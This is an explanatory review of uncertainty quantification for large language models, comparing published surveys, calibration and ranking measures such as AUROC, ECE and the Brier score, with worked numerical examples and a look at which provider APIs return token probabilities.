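# Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models: What the Surveys Conclude About Accuracy, Cost, Access and Interpretability

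## What an uncertainty score is and what the surveys cover

Uncertainty quantification for large language models is the branch of machine learning that measures how far people can trust what these models write. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. These models write false statements in the same confident tone as true ones, and researchers call the plausible false ones hallucinations. An uncertainty method gives a score to the model's answer or to the question. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) outlines the simplest use, in which software compares the score with a threshold and replaces any answer that does not meet it with "I do not know".

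Researchers have published dozens of methods for quantifying uncertainty in language models. Since 2023, a series of surveys has categorized these methods and drawn conclusions about which ones work, how much compute they need and who can use them. The surveys categorize the methods differently, and some also define "uncertainty" differently. Both differences are easier to understand after seeing how a model produces an answer.

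### How a model writes, one token at a time

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025). To generate a token, the model takes the question and its answer so far as input and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a set length.

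The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Once the model has assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens, a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. When sampling, the software divides every logit by a setting called temperature before it applies softmax. If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they become 87%, 12% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they are more even, at 51%, 31% and 19%. At temperatures close to zero, sampling behaves like greedy decoding.

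At any temperature well above zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. Many uncertainty methods use this by asking the question several times and checking how far the answers agree. In their own tests, Xia and colleagues generated one answer at temperature 0.1, which they treated as the model's final answer, and then twenty more at temperature 1 to see how widely the answers spread. Sampling is a substitute for listing every possible answer and reading off the probabilities. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that no one can do this, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

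The spread among sampled answers depends on the temperature, which the person running the test chooses. Twenty answers sampled at 0.1 will agree more than twenty sampled at 1, although the model and its logits are the same. Some of the spread is also only variation in wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which mean the same thing but share almost no tokens.

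### Why a fluent answer shows no doubt

The software discards the probabilities when it picks a token. If a model gives one surname a probability of 35% and spreads the rest over forty others, and the software picks that surname, the reader sees the same name as if its probability had been 99%. The name then becomes part of the text that the model continues. Every later token can be highly probable given the name, so the text reads smoothly even when the name was nearly a guess. Xia and colleagues give this smoothness as the reason flawed answers are hard to detect.

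Asking a model how sure it is does not reliably show whether its answer is correct. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, a user asked for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The model's answer failed a fact check, but when the user asked how sure it was, it replied that it was "100% confident". In the second, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, a person they had probably made up. The model named *The Ultimate Guide to Cooking for One*, which an internet search did not find. When they asked about its confidence, it apologised and offered *The Jewish Cookbook*, which Leah Koenig wrote.

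These anecdotes about older models are not evidence of how often the problem occurs. But they show that an uncertainty score has to supply information the printed answer leaves out, which the model either computed or could be drawn out by repeated questioning.

### Uncertainty and confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia a hundred times, and it answers "Canberra" ninety times and "Sydney" ten times. The model's uncertainty about the question depends on the spread of all its answers, and is low here because most of them are the same. Confidence is a score for a single answer. If the score is the share of times the model gave that answer, confidence is 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Sydney", so an answer can have low confidence even when the model's uncertainty about the question is low.

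Now suppose the ten other answers name ten different cities. Confidence in Canberra is still 0.9, but entropy, the usual measure of spread, rises from 0.47 to 0.80 bits. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the answers, so it can change even when confidence in the top answer doesn't.

In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish uncertainty from confidence. They write uncertainty as U(x), a function of the question alone, and confidence as C(x, s), a function of the question and a particular answer s. They argue that people conflate the two because they implicitly define uncertainty as the lack of confidence in the best answer. This definition does little harm in classification, where a program always returns its top choice, but a language model often returns a randomly sampled answer, which may not be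 its top choice.

Even greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, as Liu and colleagues note. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full answer has probability 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that full answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding takes A because it is the more probable first token, and so misses the answer with probability 0.36.

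Shorinwa and colleagues acknowledge that some of the field distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, but they treat the two as mostly interchangeable "for simplicity". Geng and colleagues had done much the same a year earlier, calling them two facets of a single principle. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that earlier reviews blurred the concepts and so invited misunderstanding. Abbasli and colleagues define uncertainty differently, as the instability of a model's confidence over many trials and tasks.

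The stricter usage is safer for anyone choosing a method because it exposes a practical limit of scores assigned to a question. A hospital can use such a score to decide which questions to pass to a doctor, but not to choose between two answers to the same question, since both get the same score. Of the 35 entries in Liu and colleagues' table of methods, 13 provide no confidence for a particular answer.

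### Two kinds of uncertainty

The surveys also share two terms from older statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains because the question has no single answer, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss and with tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training data can settle. Vague questions also create this kind of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which has no definite answer until somebody names the country. To illustrate epistemic uncertainty, Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6, but the correct digit is 5. More training on the subject would remove this uncertainty.

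The terms have survived because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. A vague question can be resolved by asking the user to clarify it, while a gap in knowledge can be addressed with a search, a better model or a human expert. A single score usually combines both kinds of uncertainty.

### Ten surveys and how they sort the field

Geng and colleagues posted the first survey of the subject in November 2023. They separated free-text generation from classification tasks and divided the generation methods into white-box and black-box. A user with white-box access can see token probabilities, internal states or weights, while a user with black-box access can see only the text. Most later surveys kept that division in some form.

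In October 2024, Huang and colleagues complained that the field relied on rules of thumb. They regrouped the methods by their underlying theory: Bayesian inference, ensembles of models or answers, information theory, and uncertainty expressed in the wording of the model's output. The drawback is that this grouping gives much space to classical techniques, such as neural networks with a probability distribution over every weight, which the same survey judges to require too much computation for models of this size. Shorinwa and colleagues, who first posted their survey in December 2024 and later published it in *ACM Computing Surveys*, sorted methods into four classes by what they use from the language model: token probabilities, statements of confidence in its output, the similarity in meaning between sampled answers, and its internal computation.

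Surveys began sorting methods by cost in March 2025, when Liu and colleagues recorded whether each method needs one generated answer, several, several plus a helper model, or further training. They also classify methods by whether the uncertainty enters through the input, the reasoning, the model's parameters or the final prediction. For practitioners, this is the most usable scheme of the early surveys, because they can estimate the cost of running a method fairly directly from the first classification.

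None of these four surveys includes experiments, but Xia and colleagues, also in March 2025, tested twelve methods on one model. Their ranking leaves out methods that need extra data or changes to the model, and therefore most methods that train a classifier to recognise errors. Abbasli and colleagues posted their review a month later, revised it until its acceptance in August 2026, and added GPT-5.2 to their tests during that time. They treat calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, as a subject equal to uncertainty.

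Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, narrowed the purpose to catching false answers. They classified each method on four separate axes rather than in a single category. The axes are the idea behind the method, the number of answers it samples, the access it needs and whether it needs training. They also ran experiments on short answers and extended them to long ones.

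Two surveys from 2026 address different questions from earlier ones. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) covers what a system can do with a score while it is still working, such as calling a search engine, asking the user to clarify or stopping a chain of reasoning early. Liang and colleagues, writing in November, examine where in the model's computation a method measures uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared between the two in June, lists more than sixty methods by six properties and tests 21 of them.

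| Survey | First posted | What it sorts methods by | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Nov 2023 | Task; access | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Oct 2024 | Underlying theory | None |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | Dec 2024 | Feature of the language model that the method uses | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Mar 2025 | Computing cost; where uncertainty enters | None |
| Xia and colleagues | Mar 2025 | Stated confidence, token probabilities and internal states, agreement, clusters of meaning | 12 methods, 1 model, 5 datasets |
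| Abbasli and colleagues | Apr 2025 | Access; uncertainty or calibration | 7 methods, 7 models, 3 datasets |
| Kang and colleagues | Oct 2025 | Idea, sampling, access, training | Selected methods, short and long answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Jan 2026 | Use in reasoning, agents and reinforcement learning | None |
| Ou and colleagues | June 2026 | Source, type, access, training, cost, evaluation | 21 methods, 5 models, 3 datasets |
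| Liang and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Where in the computation the method reads | A small test of their own ordering |

Liang and colleagues also compare 17 earlier surveys, benchmarks and position papers, some of them on neural networks in general. Only four of the 17 contain an empirical evaluation. Their list omits Abbasli and colleagues and Ou and colleagues, who ran tests, and Zhang and colleagues, who did not. Even counting these three, most of the papers ran no tests, so much of what surveys say about which methods work best is a summary of results that the methods' inventors reported. Sixteen of the 17 focus mainly on whether the answer is correct, and far fewer look at whether a score reveals a vague question.

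The access labels in these surveys are less consistent than the tables suggest. Liu and colleagues and Ou and colleagues classify semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, as a white-box method. Kang and colleagues call it gray-box, their term for methods that need token probabilities but no deeper access. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among methods that need only text. The labels differ partly because there are two versions of semantic entropy. The original weights each group of answers by token probabilities, while a later version, as Xia and colleagues explain, counts the answers in each group.

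Other contradictions between the surveys can't be explained this way. A method called P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box, and Liu and colleagues list it as white-box. White-box fits better, because the score is a token probability. The surveys also disagree about SPUQ, a method that rewords the question and compares the resulting answers. Abbasli and colleagues say it needs access to logits, while Liu and colleagues and Ou and colleagues say it needs only text.

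Cost ratings vary in the same way. Ou and colleagues give the same low consumption rating to perplexity, which is computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, and EigV-J, which compares the wording of several sampled answers. Liu and colleagues put the two in different cost classes, and on a paid service EigV-J would cost several times as much. Anyone who uses a model through an API, the interface through which a company sells the use of its model, has to check what information a method needs and how many answers it generates.

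### Four things to trade against one another

The choice of method depends on accuracy, computation, access and interpretability, and no method in these surveys is best on all four. Sampling works on nearly any model but requires running it several times per answer. A small classifier that reads internal states adds little computation per answer, but it needs labelled training data and access to the model's internals.

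Accuracy here means how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones and, where the score is a probability, how closely it matches the observed share of correct answers. Cost means the extra computation for each answer, mostly additional runs of the model, plus any training beforehand. Access means what the user must be able to see, which ranges from the output text alone to token probabilities, internal states or weights. Interpretability means whether a person can tell from the score why the answer is uncertain, for instance because the question was vague or the model lacked a fact.

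## How to judge a score by ranking and by calibration

To test an uncertainty score, researchers collect answers, score each one, and label it correct or wrong. The labels come from a rule, another model or a person, and mistakes in them distort every measure described below. Researchers can then check the score's ranking, which is how well it places correct answers above wrong ones, and its calibration, which is whether, for example, 80% of the answers scored 0.80 are correct.

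A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, as this invented example shows. A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct. Score A gives every answer 0.70. Score B gives 0.99 to 600 answers, of which 570 are correct, and 0.80 to the other 400, of which only 130 are correct.

Score A is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help find mistakes. Someone with time to check 400 answers would have to pick them at random, and would catch about 120 of the 300 errors. With Score B, the same person would check the 400 answers scored 0.80 and catch 270. Score B is badly calibrated, though. A score of 0.80 implies that 320 of those 400 answers are correct, but only 130 are.

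### Measures of ranking

The most common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and call their scores s⁺ and s⁻. Then

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every correct answer scores above every wrong one.

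The example has 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Under Score B, the correct answer scores higher in 153,900 pairs, the two tie in 52,200, and the wrong answer scores higher in 3,900. Counting each tie as half, Score B's AUROC is 180,000 out of 210,000, or 0.857. Under Score A, every pair ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The rule for ties matters because ties are common when a score takes only a few values, as when a model states its confidence in round numbers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) prints the formula without the second term, which covers ties. Read literally, that version gives Score A an AUROC of 0, as if it had ranked every pair backwards.

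The "curve" in the name plots the share of correct answers that pass a threshold against the share of wrong answers that pass it, for every possible threshold. For Score B, a threshold of 0.90 lets through 81% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so you can compute it before choosing one.

The accuracy-rejection curve is closer to how people use a score. It shows how accurate the remaining answers are after a system withholds a fraction r of them, starting with the lowest scores:

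ARC(r) = (correct answers among those kept) / ((1 − r) × N).

Accuracy is 70% with either score when the system withholds nothing. With Score B, it rises to 79% when the system withholds 200 answers and 95% at 400, then levels off because the remaining 600 answers share one score. With Score A, accuracy stays at 70%, apart from chance, however many answers the system withholds.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, called AUARC. The AUARC is 0.70 for Score A, 0.89 for Score B and 0.95 for a perfect ranking of these answers. If a score can't rank answers at all, its AUARC equals the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time would therefore reach 0.95 even with a useless score, which makes AUARC a poor way to compare scores across models.

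*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC clusters between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% at an AUROC of 0.71 meant discarding 52% of the correct answers, and the loss became negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above. Using Score B, which has an AUROC of 0.857, to lower the error rate from 30% to 5% means discarding 130 of the 700 correct answers, or 19%. The loss also depends on how the scores are distributed, so anyone planning to withhold answers should look at the whole curve.

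### Measures of calibration

Liu and colleagues write perfect calibration as E[f | C = c] = c. Here C is the confidence score and f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so among answers with confidence c, a fraction c are correct. Most scores take too many values to check this one value at a time. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

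ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ their accuracy and confₘ their average confidence. Score A has one bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. For Score B the sum is 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0.325 − 0.80| = 0.214. On average, its stated probability is about 21 percentage points off.

Shorinwa and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap rather than the average and suits safety-critical uses. For Score B it is 0.475.

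The Brier score measures how far each probability was from what happened. With pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better. Score A gets 0.210 and Score B gets 0.207, nearly the same value for two scores with almost nothing in common. The reason becomes clear from a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts:

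Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is large when the score separates good answers from bad. Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. Score A has zero reliability error and zero resolution. Score B has a resolution of 0.094, but its inflated confidence values give it a reliability error of 0.091.

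Replacing Score B's 0.99 with 0.95 and its 0.80 with 0.325 removes that loss. The ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.116. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers doesn't change.

| | Score A | Score B | Score B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| AUARC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.214 | 0 |
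| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.116 |
| Errors found by checking 400 answers | about 120 | 270 | 270 |

Only the Brier score, of the measures in the table, reflects both ranking and calibration, but its uncertainty term makes it risky for comparing models. A model with 95% accuracy and a constant confidence score of 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than that of the recalibrated Score B, even though a constant confidence score cannot separate correct answers from errors.

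### Recalibration, and what it can't repair

The change from 0.80 to 0.325 is an example of recalibration, which means learning from labelled answers how often answers with a given score are correct, and reporting that frequency instead of the score. Shorinwa and colleagues list two standard techniques, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, neither of which changes the model.

Platt scaling passes the score s through an S-shaped curve,

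g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

and chooses a and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For Score B the best fit is about a = 19.3 and b = −16.2, which turns 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.80 into 0.325. The input need not be a probability. Entropy, for instance, can exceed 1 and rises as answers disagree, but Platt scaling with a negative a converts it into a chance of being correct.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being correct never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled answers by score and computes the accuracy at each score. Wherever accuracy falls from one score to the next, it merges the two groups of answers and uses their combined accuracy. Suppose the scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 each have 100 answers, of which 40, 60 and 50 respectively are correct. Isotonic regression keeps 0.40 for the lowest score and gives 0.55 to the other two.

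Neither technique can find errors that the original score missed. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, and a strictly increasing curve preserves that ranking. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may shift AUROC slightly because each tied pair counts as half correct, but it never moves a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one. If a wrong answer and a correct one both score 0.99, they will still share a score after recalibration.

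*EpiCaR* (2026) similarly describes AUROC as unaffected by changes in temperature or logit scale. That holds when the score is a single number passed through an increasing curve, but it can fail when someone changes the temperature of a whole token distribution and uses the top token's probability as the score. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.52 on one question, with a single rival at 0.48. On another question it has 0.45, with 55 rivals at 0.01 each. Halving the temperature changes the top probabilities to 0.54 and 0.97, which reverses the order of the two questions.

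Better ranking requires new information, such as a second signal or the subject of the question, but adding signals doesn't guarantee it. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 how likely each of 200 legal cases was to end in a finding of a violation. The model's own scores had an AUROC of 0.851, which fell to 0.783 when the researchers ran the model through a pipeline that combined several sources of uncertainty. With only 200 cases, the estimates are rough. A model that only counted words reached 0.831 through the same pipeline, and its confidence interval overlapped with those of all the other models.

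Sampling error determines how much labelled data recalibration needs. With 40 labelled answers from Score B's lower group, the estimate of 32.5% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Cutting that to 5 points takes about 340 labelled answers from the group, or roughly 850 overall, since the group makes up 40% of the answers. Isotonic regression needs more data as the number of distinct scores grows, because there are fewer labels for each score. Platt scaling uses all the labels to estimate two numbers, so it can work with fewer labels, but it will be wrong wherever the true relationship between score and accuracy doesn't follow its curve.

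Recalibration can also fail when the questions change. The map from 0.80 to 0.325 is based on how often one model was right on one set of questions. It still holds if new questions only change the share of answers in each group. But if the new questions are harder, the model might get 80% of the upper group right instead of 95%, and 15% of the lower group instead of 32.5%. With group sizes unchanged, the recalibrated score's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.16, while its AUROC would fall only from 0.857 to 0.814. A reviewer could still use the score to find most of the errors, but its probabilities would be too high.

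Small changes to a question can shift calibration. *Calibrated?* (2026) added a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where neither was clinically relevant. ECE often got worse, most of all when the question mentioned both homosexuality and a religion. The effect on ranking varied by model. AUROC fell by up to 3.7 percentage points for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, and rose for GPT-5.1. The study did not test recalibration, but a map fitted to the original questions could not correct an error that appears only in the altered ones.

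### How ECE can mislead

The choice of bins can hide a calibration error completely. For example, a Score C might give 0.65 to 500 answers, of which 450 are correct, and 0.75 to another 500, of which 250 are correct. With five bins of equal width, both values fall between 0.6 and 0.8. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.70, so the ECE is 0. With ten bins, the two values fall into separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.25 in each, and the ECE is 0.25. Score C also ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.26.

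Researchers have no common convention for bins. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* uses ten of equal width, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten with equal numbers of answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports results for both fifteen and ten equal-width bins. With fifteen bins, the paper's probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input) had an ECE of 0.050, clearly worse than the 0.037 for stated confidence. With ten bins, the two were almost equal, at 0.034 and 0.033.

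More bins can't reveal errors that cancel among answers with the same score. Suppose Score A's 1,000 answers cover 500 history questions, of which the model got 450 right, and 500 arithmetic questions, of which it got 250 right. The score of 0.70 is 20 points too low for history and 20 points too high for arithmetic, but the overall ECE is still 0. These errors show up only when ECE is calculated separately for each subject. Shorinwa and colleagues mention one remedy, multicalibration, which requires calibration within each subgroup as well as overall.

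Recalibrating each subject separately would give 0.90 to history answers and 0.50 to arithmetic answers. This improves the score, but it can also make the score look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it is. AUROC over all 1,000 answers rises from 0.5 to 0.74, although the score still does not separate right history answers from wrong ones. A buyer whose questions are all about history would gain nothing from the higher AUROC. When a study pools several datasets, readers therefore need the AUROC within each one.

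ECE is also biased upwards in small tests, because the accuracy in a bin differs from its confidence by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error. A perfectly calibrated score with values near 0.7, tested on 200 answers in ten bins of 20, would have an ECE of about 0.08. With 2,000 answers, it would be about 0.03. Two methods whose ECE differs by 0.02 on a few hundred questions may therefore be equally well calibrated.

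A constant score can have an ECE of zero, as Score A shows. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out this weakness and contrast ECE with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

### Studies that measured both properties

Ghosh and colleagues found something close to Score A in real models. They tested five of Alibaba's small open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. They compared stated confidence, the probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers. The fairest comparison uses recalibrated scores on the 842 questions that had all three. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

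| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE of the three scores and agreement has the worst. The order is reversed for resolution and the Brier score. Stated confidence did well on ECE because its recalibrated values stayed close to the models' average accuracy. In nine of the ten model-dataset combinations behind these figures, those values never exceeded 0.50.

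Pooling makes all three signals look better here than they are. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each combination separately, so part of the resolution comes from some datasets being easier than others. Similarly, they report that the correlation between stated confidence and the probe, pooled over all the questions, rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration, mostly because of differences in difficulty. But all three signals were tested on the same questions, so pooling alone can't easily explain the twofold gap in resolution between agreement and stated confidence.

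Ou and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested 16 methods on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with trivia questions. Ecc, which measures how widely sampled answers are scattered, had the best ECE, at 0.406, and the best Brier score, but the worst AUROC, at 0.366. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones, so reversing the score would have given 0.634. Perplexity, a token-probability score, had one of the best AUROCs, at 0.710, but the second-worst ECE, at 0.739.

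Every ECE in that test was above 0.40, so none of these scores was usable as a probability. Several of the methods produce entropies or counts of distinct meanings, which researchers must map to the range 0 to 1 to compute an ECE. The ECE figures depend heavily on the mapping they chose, so they are weak evidence about the methods themselves.

Two further studies from 2026 found the same split between ranking and calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that confidence separated correct from wrong answers well across several model families but had a high ECE. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* compared methods on models that write out long chains of reasoning. The method with the best AUROC processes the whole chain as one text, but it did not have the best ECE.

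*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* interprets this as a persistent trade-off and suggests "a fundamental tension" between the two properties. Recalibration is evidence against that view, because a user with enough labelled answers of the right kind can take the method with the best ranking and correct its probabilities without lowering its AUROC. Recalibration can't fix poor ranking in the same way. Score A gives every answer the same value, and changing that value won't separate the wrong answers from the right ones. For a user who has such labels, ranking should therefore matter more in choosing a method. A user without them can't correct the probabilities, so calibration on similar questions matters just as much.

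### Which measures the surveys use

The surveys emphasise different properties. Liang et al. classify Geng et al. and Shorinwa et al. as discussing only calibration measures, and Xia et al. as using only ranking. Liu et al. and Kang et al. cover both, while Huang et al. discuss neither. None of these six covers scoring rules such as the Brier score.

Papers that propose methods evaluate them mostly by ranking. Liang and colleagues counted 146 papers that test whether a score predicts correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. They add that papers often present ranking results as evidence of calibration. A buyer who reads that a method is "well calibrated" should check whether the claim rests on ECE, which measures calibration, or AUROC, which measures ranking.

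Ou and colleagues use the widest range of measures of any survey that ran its own tests. Three measure ranking (AUROC, AUARC and the area under the precision-recall curve) and three measure calibration (ECE, maximum calibration error and the Brier score). They treat the seventh, the area under the risk-coverage curve, as measuring a separate property called coverage. Liang and colleagues class it as a ranking measure, and Ou and colleagues' own results support this. In the trivia test on Qwen3-1.7B, this area and AUARC add up to 100%, within rounding, for all 16 methods, so the two measures give the same information. The survey's overall league table averages all seven measures and therefore counts this result twice.

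Liu and colleagues object to relying on ranking measures at all. They argue that AUROC and AUARC often fail to capture "meaningful" uncertainty because they do not distinguish a confidently wrong answer from a wrong one given with suitable doubt. Score B supports their argument. Recalibration lowers the confidence of its 270 errors in the lower group from 0.80 to 0.325, a large difference to a reader, but the AUROC stays at 0.857. This is a reason to report a second measure alongside AUROC, not to drop AUROC, since ECE and the Brier score both reflect the change.

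Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense go further and call AUROC less interpretable than calibration and less useful for deployment. They are right about systems that use the value of the score itself, for example by multiplying the probability of an error by the loss it would cause. But AUROC is more useful for a team that can check a fixed number of answers a day, because only the order of the scores matters and Score A would leave the team choosing at random.

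Model developers publish little that would help with either use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4, including how training on human feedback affected it, but not for later releases.

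## Signals available through an API: token probabilities and stated confidence

Most companies that use a large language model send text to the developer's servers through an API and get text back, sometimes with the probability of each token. Many of the uncertainty scores in the surveys require these probabilities, but several of the main closed models of 2026 do not return them.

### What the providers return

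According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, developers can request the log probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Not every model accepts this request. Recent models are mostly reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before the answer. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the request for token probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide.

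Google offered token probabilities for its Gemini models and then withdrew them from newer ones. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the range as 1 to 20 candidates. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. A reply confirmed that Gemini 3.X models no longer return the probabilities and described this as intended. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported getting them from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the service began rejecting the request. An uncertainty method built on token probabilities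 can therefore stop working even if the customer changes nothing.

The failure is harder to notice with Claude. Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API, but *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to doing this, lists the field for token probabilities as ignored. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, warns that most unsupported fields produce no error. A program that requests probabilities this way gets an ordinary answer without them.

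| Model | Token probabilities | Candidates per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.X | No | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Vertex AI | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Claude, through OpenAI's software | No, and no error | None |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | Yes | Whole vocabulary |

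Most surveys put token probabilities and full weights in one white-box class, which doesn't distinguish the second row from the last. A customer using GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off can compute perplexity but can't read the model's internal states, and so can't use any method that trains a probe. Kang and colleagues' gray-box class describes this customer's access better, but a buyer still needs to know how many candidate tokens the provider returns and whether it returns them with reasoning on.

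The same providers restrict temperature. OpenAI tells developers to remove that setting too when reasoning is on. For Claude 4.7 and later, Anthropic lists any temperature below 1 as an error and reduces any value above 1 to 1. Xia and colleagues' test needs a final answer at temperature 0.1, so it would not run on these models.

### Token probabilities after reasoning

Token probabilities would be less useful for reasoning models even if providers returned them. The model writes its answer y after a chain of reasoning r, so the probability of the answer tokens is p(y | x, r), which depends on that particular chain. The probability of the answer to the question itself is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

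p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r).

Suppose half of a model's reasoning chains on an arithmetic problem lead to 42 and half to 44. After each chain, the model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Its overall probability of answering 42 is therefore only 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50. The answer token's probability leaves out the uncertainty about which chain the model will write, and an API customer can recover that uncertainty only by running the model several times.

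Switching reasoning off restores the ordinary meaning of the probabilities, but the answers are then often worse on hard problems. The probabilities also apply only to those answers, because OpenAI returns them for tokens a model writes and not for text a developer supplies. A developer therefore can't paste in an answer from GPT-6 Astra and get GPT-6 Luna's probability for each token.

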